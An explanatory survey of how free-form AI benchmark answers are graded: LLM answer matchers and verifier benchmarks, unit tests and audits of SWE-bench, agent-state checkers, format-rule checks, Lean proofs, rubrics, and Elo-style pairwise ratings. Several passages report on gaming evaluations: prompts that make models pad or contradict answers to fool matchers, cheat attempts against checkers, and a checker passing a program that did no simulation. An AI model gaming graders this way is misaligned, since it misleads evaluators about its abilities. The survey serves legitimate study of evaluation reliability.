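MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, are a better test because many of their answers are in words. Two of the researchers independently graded free-form responses from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They graded 800 responses on MMLU-Pro, each to a different question, and 792 on GPQA-Diamond, where all four models answered every question. They used web search and calculators, and accepted numerical answers within 1% of the reference. Grading took about a minute for each MMLU-Pro response and about five minutes for the four responses to each GPQA-Diamond question.

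The graders also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and whether it had only one correct answer. Many questions failed, some because they are meaningless without the options, such as "Which of the following options is correct?", and others because they rely on the options to show how detailed the answer should be. DeepSeek-V3 had already cut MMLU-Pro to 5,500 questions, and only 493 of the 800 that people examined passed both tests. If those 800 are typical, a little over a quarter of the original benchmark would remain. A larger share of GPQA-Diamond passed, 126 of its 198 questions.

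Converting MMLU-Pro to a free-form format removed a larger share of the questions in law, psychology and history than in subjects with numerical answers. The free-form version therefore has a higher proportion of science and engineering questions than the original.

On the remaining questions, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference answer agreed with the human graders less closely, and multiple-choice results agreed even less. More than 80% of the errors made by the strongest judges without the reference were wrong answers accepted as correct.

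This comparison somewhat favours matching. The graders were not experts in every subject, so they too compared each response with the reference answer. Their grades show that a matcher compares answers much as a careful person would, but not whether the reference answers are correct. If a reference answer was wrong and a judge accepted a correct response, the study would count that as the judge's mistake.

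Models scored lower without the options. Chandak and colleagues report a drop of over 20% across models on the suitable GPQA-Diamond questions, where the best model they tested scored 60%. The models' ranking also changed. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the ranking on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to climb. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers optimise these last three for chat, where users don't supply options, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

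The choice of matcher mattered much less. Using DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B as the matcher produced slightly different rankings, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The ranked models are all old now, so their specific order matters less than the fact that a change of format could alter it.

Options can also help a grader after the model has answered. *A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A program compares the response with versions of the correct answer and versions of the wrong ones, and marks the response correct if the closest match is a correct version. Because the program only has to find the closest match, nobody has to set a similarity threshold. The method agreed with human annotators 96% of the time across three datasets. However, it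 needs a list of wrong answers, and a mistake that isn't on the list could be closest to the correct answer and be marked correct.

### Where a reference answer is not enough

Chandak and colleagues tested answer matching only on questions with one correct answer, which could be worded in different ways. When a question has many correct answers, such as "Name a Dutch soccer player", a matcher that follows its instructions will reject any correct player the benchmark's makers didn't list as a reference.

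Some tasks, such as producing a graph that contains a cycle, are easier to check directly than by matching the response to a reference answer. Matching also works poorly for translations, summaries, proofs and code, where two good responses can differ in far more than wording.

Even when a question has a unique answer, a response can be equivalent to the reference and still be wrong. For example, if the question asks the model to simplify an expression, the unsimplified expression is mathematically equal to the reference but is not a correct answer. A matcher therefore needs the question as well as the response and the reference.

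A model might also write answers designed to fool the matcher. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, prompted models to pad their answers, to give several vague answers when unsure, or to state the correct answer and later contradict it. These tricks mostly lowered the scores from four fairly small matchers. One of the four, Gemma 2 2B, was also unreliable because it gave far higher scores on GPQA-Diamond than the others and passed every response in some groups. Matchers that had to answer "correct" or "incorrect" were harder to fool than those that could give partial credit.

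This result is reassuring about simple tricks, but Khatore and colleagues used the same fixed prompts for every question. A developer who trained a model against a particular matcher could find more effective ones. Chandak and colleagues suggest also publishing a multiple-choice score, so that readers would be suspicious of a model that does well only under the matcher.

### How accurate matchers are on harder cases

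Researchers have built several benchmarks to test matchers, which they often call verifiers. Each case contains a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a human verdict on whether the response is correct. Two unrelated benchmarks are both called VerifyBench, and a third is called VerifierBench.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,000 reasoning questions with one correct and one incorrect response. Qwen3-32B graded 95.8% of the responses correctly when given the reference answer and 78.9% without it. For most other models, accuracy also fell by between 5 and 19 percentage points without the reference.

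The same researchers built a harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, from responses on which five strong models had split three to two. The best general model, GPT-4o, graded about 72% of these correctly. This is only slightly better than rejecting every response, which would score 70.9% because 709 of the 1,000 are wrong. Common mistakes included rejecting a list of values for being in a different order from the reference when the order didn't matter.

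The other *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one long response from QwQ-32B. Li and colleagues compared general models with matchers trained for the job, such as the xVerify family. When graders had to give a verdict almost immediately, the largest xVerify model was 91.0% accurate and the best general model 85.3%. When allowed to reason first, Qwen3-14B, a general model, reached 91.1%. The main benefit of training may therefore be that the matcher needs less reasoning to reach similar accuracy, at least on these questions.

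In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced VerifierBench and a family of trained matchers called CompassVerifier. They collected more than 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed, since these were easy to grade. They used the remaining responses that DeepSeek-V3 graded the same way under several prompts as training data. People graded the cases still in dispute, and most of the useful ones went into the test set. The largest version of CompassVerifier was 90.8% accurate overall but only 84.1% in mathematics. General models had particular trouble with answers containing a sequence of items that must all match.

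| Benchmark | Cases | A strong general model | A trained matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | 2,000, half of them correct | Qwen3-32B: 95.8% | None tested |
| VerifyBench-Hard (Yan and colleagues) | 1,000 disputed cases, 29% correct | GPT-4o: 72.6% | CompassVerifier-32B: 89.7% |
| VerifyBench (Li and colleagues) | 3,989, of which 45% correct | Qwen3-14B: 91.1% | xVerify-9B-C: 91.0% |
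| VerifierBench (Liu and colleagues) | Mostly disputed cases | GPT-4.1: 81.1% | CompassVerifier-32B: 90.8% |

CompassVerifier has an advantage on VerifierBench because its training data came from the same collection of responses. Its result on VerifyBench-Hard is more convincing, although Liu and colleagues obtained it with their own prompt. The prompt makes a large difference to general models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.5% on VerifyBench-Hard with that prompt and 62.4% in the tests by Yan and colleagues. CompassVerifier-32B fell only to 86.8% when Liu and colleagues switched to the benchmark's own prompt. Anyone who publishes a score based on answer matching should therefore give the matcher's prompt as well as its name, much as they should give the checker's settings with an exact-match score.

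The researchers chose the disputed cases because models had trouble with them, so a matcher that gets a fifth or a quarter of them wrong won't necessarily do as badly on ordinary responses. The 95.8% accuracy on Yan and colleagues' main set is probably a better guide for a typical mix of short answers, though that set has equal numbers of four answer types, which few real benchmarks have.

### Questions written to have one short answer

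Converting old multiple-choice questions wastes many of them, so some benchmark makers now write questions that don't need options. Chandak and colleagues give two examples: SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers, and BrowseComp, which tests models that search the web. The creators of both asked question writers for single, indisputable answers that wouldn't change over time. This makes answers easy to match but excludes any question on which experts could reasonably disagree.

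Humanity's Last Exam takes a similar approach to expert knowledge. According to Epoch AI, it has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that models had passed 90% on MMLU and similar benchmarks, which left little room to measure progress. The makers also wanted questions that a quick web search couldn't answer. According to Scale Labs, they used models with search to find and remove searchable questions, then replaced some from a reserve.

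When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Tools can let a model look up facts or run calculations, so a score with tools measures more than what the model knows.

The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, all with free-form answers. Each model gets one attempt without tools, and a language model checks whether its answer matches the reference answer. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026), the firm reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

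The 68% and the 74.2% come from different models, question sets and rules about tools, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which set is harder. Grading can also shift such scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its evaluations, including Humanity's Last Exam. More robust grading raised scores slightly across these evaluations and left the overall ranking of models largely unchanged.

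## Checking by running: unit tests, environment states and format rules

A grader can run a program and check what it does, which works better than comparing the program with a recorded answer. Similar checks are possible when an agent (a model that acts through software tools) has changed a database, a text must obey a word limit, or a model writes a proof in a formal language. All of these tasks are verifiable, although their answers are free-form.

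### Tests as a stand-in for the set of correct programs

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. A test of a sorting function might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. A pass shows that the code works on the tested inputs, but not how it handles other inputs or whether anyone could read or maintain it.

Let $A_Q$ again be the set of correct answers, here programs, and let $P_T$ be the set of programs that pass a test suite $T$. False acceptances are the programs in $P_T$ but not in $A_Q$, and false rejections are the reverse. Adding tests can only shrink the set that passes:

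$$T \subseteq T' \implies P_{T'} \subseteq P_T.$$

Adding tests to a suite never makes it accept more wrong programs, but it can make it reject more correct ones if a new test requires something the task didn't ask for.

Both effects show up in studies that Gupta and Joshi survey. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but only about half of these were wrong. When language models wrote extra tests to repair weak suites, their tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the known correct solution.

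### SWE-bench and its two sets of tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes each task from an issue (a bug report or request) that a developer had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch.

The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. Fail-to-Pass tests fail before the patch and must pass after it, which is evidence that the problem is fixed. Pass-to-Pass tests pass before the patch and must still pass after it, which is evidence that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both sets.

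Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that these tests come only from the files the original developer changed, and that some passing patches cause failures elsewhere in the project. A passing result also does not show that the project's maintainers would accept the patch.

In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The review removed many unclear issues and unfair tests, but it also narrowed the benchmark. According to Brand and Denain, an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the remaining tasks in under an hour. Real issues are often vaguer than the ones that were kept, and vague issues are hard to test automatically.

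### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of those audited had serious defects in the tests or the description.

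In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. For example, one developer had fixed three issues in a single change, and the tests covered all three although the model was given only one.

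The defective problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. But OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so its audit was suited to finding false rejections and could find few false acceptances. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a deliberate search for false acceptances found wrong patches that passed the tests in 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

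OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on benchmark problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem never explicitly asked for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the release of the real project that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 try to get three other models to reveal what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from another fix, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task when given only its ID.

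These examples show that contamination can interact with bad tests. If a test requires a name that the prompt doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage over one that can only diagnose the bug. The examples don't show how many points contamination adds to a score.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

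An automated filter examined the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of these tasks followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the other, five experienced engineers formed a view of each task before seeing the filter's analysis. They marked 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

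The defects fall into four types, which push scores in different directions.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't mention | Rejects good work |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check requirements that nobody could reasonably infer | Rejects good work |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to behaviour that the tests contradict | Rejects work that follows the prompt |
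| Low-coverage tests | The tests miss part of the requested feature | Accepts bad work |

The engineers and the agents differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Finding this defect requires imagining an incomplete solution that would pass the tests, which may be harder than explaining why a given solution failed.

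The top score of 80.3% also looks odd if 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 70%, so at least ten points must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests could account for some of those points. Models may also have guessed or remembered what the strict tests required.

### Checking what an agent leaves behind

Some agent benchmarks simulate a workplace, such as a bank's customer service system. The agent might have to submit a card application and record why a customer is closing an account. A checker can inspect the records after the agent has finished. A pass shows that the inspected records are correct, but not whether the agent was polite or truthful to the customer, or whether it changed anything the checker doesn't inspect. Other benchmarks check which software functions the agent called and with what inputs. This reveals more about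 the agent's method but can penalise an unexpected route to the right result.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, collected 267 tasks from existing agent and coding benchmarks and dropped 45 because of confirmed defects in their checkers or answer keys. The dropped tasks included all 37 taken from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

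The researchers used the remaining 222 tasks to test whether models can write checkers themselves. For each task, a model saw the instructions and the environment, then wrote a program to pass or fail any attempt. The researchers ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, which included alternative correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and attempts to cheat the checker. Their benchmark is unrelated to the VerifierBench for answer matchers.

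All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. The overall score adds the two rates and subtracts 100, so a checker that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. With all the models running on the same agent software, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1.

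In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. One checker for the bank task rejected all nine valid solutions because each used a harmless database query that was missing from its list of permitted operations. The model had never managed to confirm that its checker would pass a complete correct solution. Other models did confirm this, but only with solutions that fitted their own assumptions. Testing a checker properly takes several correct solutions that differ in ways the task allows.

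Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in their own benchmark. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, they had agents repair old software that no longer ran and rebuild industrial programs from public specifications. While building and auditing the checkers, they found 28 defects, of which 24 made a checker reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. They had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

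Liu and colleagues found four thresholds that could not be met with the method the specification prescribed. They did this by solving every case with that method and measuring the error. Other defects, like some wrong answer keys, came to light when several models independently gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. In one case, three models agreed exactly on some currency figures, and the reference had used a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another, four models agreed but the reference was right.

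The more serious of the two false acceptances was in a fluid simulation task. The checker relied on the error figure reported by the submitted program, so a 134-line program that did no simulation could get full marks. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim based on this task. A checker should calculate such figures itself from the program's output.

The ratio of 24 to two may reflect how people look for defects as much as how common the defects are. People investigate surprising failures, but a wrong answer that passes usually goes unnoticed.

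### Format rules

Instruction-following benchmarks add rules to a prompt, such as a word limit, and check each with a small program. IFEval has about 540 prompts and 25 types of rule, and the newer, harder IFBench has 58 types, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* lists 294 prompts, and a response passes only if it satisfies every rule in its prompt.

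If the checking program is correct, a pass shows that the response followed the format rules, but not that it is good. One IFBench prompt asks for a proof about metric spaces, with two statements for every question. The score depends only on that ratio, so a false proof could pass. Another prompt requires the word "labyrinth" exactly five times. The sample response includes a sentence that just repeats "labyrinth within labyrinth". The response failed, but a word counter would not penalise that sentence if the totals were correct.

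Even simple rules can be hard to check with a program. A third prompt asks for quotations nested at least three deep. The sample response nests them only two deep but still passes, perhaps because the program counted apostrophes as quotation marks.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models overfit to a small set of rules and had difficulty with new ones. A high score on familiar rules is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow other instructions. The paper also acknowledges that checkable rules can seem contrived, and that many of the constraints real users set are hard to check. A request to "sound confident but not pushy" would be an example.

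### Proofs and the statements they prove

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel is a small program that checks whether a proof follows the rules of logic. Passing this check is stronger evidence than passing tests, because a proof covers every case that the statement covers. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, distinguishes three questions: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software works properly, and whether the formal statement means what people intended. If the software works properly, a pass shows that the statement follows from the axioms, but it can't show that the statement means what people intended.

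In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they certified it within about a day. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. One critic objected that a condition in the proof was true by definition. Schiller rebuilt the archive and confirmed this, but pointed out that a trivial intermediate step doesn't invalidate a proof that a sound checker has accepted.

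The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a few lines long and many experts have read it, but a benchmark may have hundreds of statements, often translated from ordinary language by a model. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, including 398 defects that Lean could confirm, such as false statements and contradictory assumptions. Several versions contain the same problems, so these counts aren't error rates.

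Some defects come from missing assumptions, and others come from Lean's conventions. With natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean, so a formula that looks right can mean something else. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) reports automatic checks of every benchmark task and a comparison by hand of selected high-risk statements with the original mathematics.

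Faulty statements can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 problems with confirmed defects, and neither model solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three problems and the other solved two. On ProofNet, many faulty statements were easier than the intended problems, and correcting them lowered the models' pass rates.

A statement can also be faithful to its source and still miss the intended problem. In 2025, the AI system Aristotle proved a version of problem 124 from the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a mistake in the formalisation. But Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, traces the error to Erdős himself, who had left out a key assumption. Without that assumption, the problem followed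 from a known result.

Requiring a formal proof can also make a model look weaker at mathematics than it is. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. To get credit, a model had to both find a proof and write it in Lean, which can be much more work. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, on distances between points, its proof in ordinary language took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

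## Grading free-form answers with rubrics and with pairwise comparison

Benchmark makers have to rely on judgement to grade free-form answers such as a condolence letter or a market report, and they usually use a rubric or pairwise comparison. With a rubric, judges score each response separately. In pairwise comparison, they only choose which of two responses is better, and a statistical model turns many of these votes into ratings.

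### Writing and marking the criteria

A good criterion leaves the grader little to decide. In CL-bench, where a model must learn from material in the prompt, the grader answers yes or no to every criterion. One criterion requires the response to give the documented budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* as $447 million net or $533 million gross. The grader can check this without knowing about film finance because the expert who wrote the criterion supplied the figures.

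Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 31,607 criteria for the benchmark's 1,899 tasks, an average of 16.6 per task. The tasks draw on 500 sets of source material, and preparing each set, including its tasks and criteria, took about 20 hours. GPT-5.1 marks the responses. When people checked its marks on 100 responses, they found them more than 90% accurate.

OpenAI led the development of HealthBench, which contains 5,000 simulated conversations between a patient or other layperson and a doctor. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), a paper on treatment planning that uses the benchmark, 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to HealthBench over a year. Its grading criteria cover things like factual accuracy and whether the response refers the patient for more urgent care when necessary. Each criterion carries a positive or negative number of points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*,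 2025). A negative criterion describes something a response shouldn't do, so a response that meets it loses points.

*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines rubrics with reference answers written by people. It has 1,050 samples from 11 tasks, such as summarising legal cases and writing clinical notes, across nine fields. Experts developed the rubrics for six tasks, and the researchers expanded existing evaluation protocols for the other five. The rubric for legal summaries took more than 10 hours of expert work.

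To grade a response, one model extracts what it says about each item in the rubric, such as the remedy that a plaintiff wants. GPT-4o then compares this with the same item from the reference answer. If the reference lists damages and an injunction, a response that lists only damages gets credit for precision, because everything in it is in the reference, but not for recall, because it omits the injunction. A response that lists damages, an injunction and legal fees gets credit for recall but not for precision. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall across all the items. This makes the grading more concrete, but a response that correctly includes legal fees loses marks if the reference mistakenly omits them.

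The best of the 11 models that Ruan and colleagues tested scored 26.8%. Models produced content for more than 67% of the required items, but that content was often inaccurate. A grader that checked only whether each item was present would have given much higher scores.

To validate the comparison step, Ruan and colleagues measured how closely GPT-4o agreed with another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Cohen's kappa was between 0.81 and 0.89 on the four tasks they examined. This is good evidence that the two judges apply the criteria the same way, but weaker evidence that they apply them correctly, since both models can make the same mistake.

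The grader also can't check claims against sources it isn't given. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of simulated office projects, gives its grader the task, one criterion and the submitted files, but not the outside sources those files cite. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the grader should check that a citation is present, specific and well formed, and shouldn't fail it just because the source is unavailable. An invented figure with a plausible citation could therefore pass, unless one of the criteria gives the right figure.

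### From marks to a score

One way to combine the marks is a weighted share, where the evaluator adds up the points for every criterion the response meets and divides by the total points of the positive criteria. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C, and a rubric for the answer has five criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
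|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent medical care | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Asks about feeding and drowsiness | +5 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to take the temperature accurately | +3 | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | 10/20 = 50% | 12/20 = 60% |

Response A leaves out the most important advice and still gets half the marks. Response B scores higher despite recommending a drug that can be dangerous for children. The weights are judgements too, though they look precise. Another physician could reasonably have set the aspirin penalty at 15 points, which would cut B's score to 25% and put A ahead.

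Under CL-bench's stricter rule, a model solves a task only if its response meets every criterion. One task asks for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and tells the model to use a function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, which doesn't exist in the drone system's documentation. But its alternative plan left out a mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't specify the drone or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria, so it would have scored 50% with equally weighted partial credit, but it scored zero under the strict rule.

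Zero seems right for that task, because nobody could use half a flight plan. The same argument applies to a legal brief with one invented precedent. But a strict rule makes the overall score hard to interpret. Suppose an answer has 20 criteria and meets each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average it meets 95% of them, but the probability that it meets all of them is only

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

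The result also depends on how finely the rubric's author divides the requirements. The longest rubric in CL-bench has 114 criteria, and a response with the same 95% chance of meeting each one would meet all of them about 0.3% of the time.

In practice, a model's failures are rarely independent. A model might fail every criterion on 5% of the tasks and meet every criterion on the rest, which would make both the average share and the strict score 95%. Or each of its responses might miss one criterion out of 20, which would give an average share of 95% and a strict score of zero. The strict score therefore can't be calculated from the average share, and a benchmark is more informative if it publishes both than if it publishes only one.

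GPT-5.1 had the highest CL-bench score in the tests by Dou and colleagues, 23.7%. A model could get this score while meeting about 92% of the criteria, if every task had 16.6 criteria that all had to be met and the model's successes were independent.

Marking errors also accumulate under the strict rule. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of the criteria that a response meets, a perfect answer to a task with 20 equally weighted criteria still averages 97% when scored by the share of criteria met, but it passes all 20 only 54% of the time ($0.97^{20}$). It therefore matters whether the 90% accuracy of CL-bench's grader refers to complete responses or to single criteria, and the description by Dou and colleagues fits either reading. If it refers to complete responses, most final verdicts are right. If it refers to single criteria, and the judge wrongly rejected 10% of those that a response met,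 a perfect answer to an average task would pass about 17% of the time.

Some benchmarks compromise by giving an automatic zero only for certain failures. FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to real software projects with tests and a rubric, gives zero if the change fails any "blocking" check. In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, three models judge each piece of work. The score for a task is the share of judges who pass the work on every criterion, but a single material hallucination (an invented fact that matters) reduces it to zero. These rules require someone to decide in advance which mistakes are unacceptable, which is often easier than agreeing on an exact weight for every criterion.

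### How votes become ratings

In a pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two responses and doesn't have to decide how good either one is. The best-known source of these comparisons is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two models respond, and the visitor votes for one before seeing their names. Lambert lists Arena among the standard evaluations of the chat era, along with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

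The simplest summary of the votes would be each model's win rate, but a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}.$$

A program looks for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Most leaderboards then convert the strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If $R_i$ is the rating of model $i$ on that scale, the same formula becomes

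$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and the probability is $1/(1 + 0.562)$, or 64%.

| Rating gap | Probability that the higher-rated model wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A lead of 50 points can look decisive on a leaderboard, but the lower-rated model would still win about three comparisons in seven.

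Bradley-Terry can also predict the result between two models that have never been compared directly. Suppose model A beats model B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 64 of 100. A's rating is then 100 points above B's and 200 points above C's, so A should beat C about 76% of the time.

### What a rating depends on

Predictions like this are reliable only if a single number can describe how good each model is, and votes don't always fit that pattern. Suppose A and C are now compared 100 times and win 50 votes each, perhaps because C is strongest on the kinds of prompt where A is weakest. No set of three ratings can reproduce all three results, so the program finds the closest fit, which puts A only 33 points above B. The gap was 100 points before C was added, although A still wins 64% of the votes against B and neither model has changed. A model's rating therefore depends on which other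 models are included.

A rating also has no absolute zero. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 to every model's rating wouldn't change any prediction. Somebody has to set the scale by giving one model a fixed rating. Artificial Analysis fixes GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, at 1000 in AA-Briefcase, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 in GDPval-AA, another of its benchmarks. A rating of 1300 would therefore be 300 points above the reference model in AA-Briefcase and 300 points below it in GDPval-AA. If every model improved by the same amount, the gaps between them would stay the same, so the ratings alone wouldn't show the improvement.

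Ratings also depend on the voters and their prompts. Arena's visitors choose what to ask, so its ratings reflect their preferences on the prompts they submit. If more of them asked for help with code, a model that was good at code would be rated higher. Visitors also vary in how well they can judge the answers. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness may be unable to tell which of two confident replies is wrong.

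Some statistical models allow for unreliable voters. Artificial Analysis calculates its AA-Briefcase ratings with Crowd-BT, a version of Bradley-Terry that adds a term for the quality of the judge. In the usual form of Crowd-BT, a judge of quality $\eta$ votes for model $i$ with probability

$$\eta p + (1 - \eta)(1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that $i$ is better. If $p$ is 64% and $\eta$ is 0.9, the judge votes for model $i$ about 61% of the time. Careless votes pull results towards 50% and make models look more alike than they are, and the extra term corrects for this. It can't correct for a preference that all the judges share, such as a liking for long answers.

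### Blind comparison by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of Arena's problems by setting the tasks and choosing the voters. It introduced 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks they wrote on their own work. A task might require a spreadsheet, slides or a legal document, and would take an expert about seven hours on average.

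For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's. They saw the request and reference files, and ranked the unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The style could still sometimes identify a model. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

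Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original tests, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues also report win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o and 39.0% for GPT-5. If every non-win counts as a loss, GPT-4o is about 338 Elo points below the human experts and GPT-5 about 78 points below. The Bradley-Terry model would then predict that GPT-5 beats GPT-4o in about 82% of direct comparisons, although the two models were compared only with people.

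A GDPval win rate is easier to interpret than an Arena rating because the opponent is always a human expert. But a loss doesn't show whether the model's work was usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human version. About 29% of all ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert thought GPT-5 should have won.

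OpenAI also trained a model to imitate the professionals' choices. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues coded each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If $H$ is a professional's verdict and $G$ is the automated grader's, agreement is the average of

$$1 - |H - G|.$$

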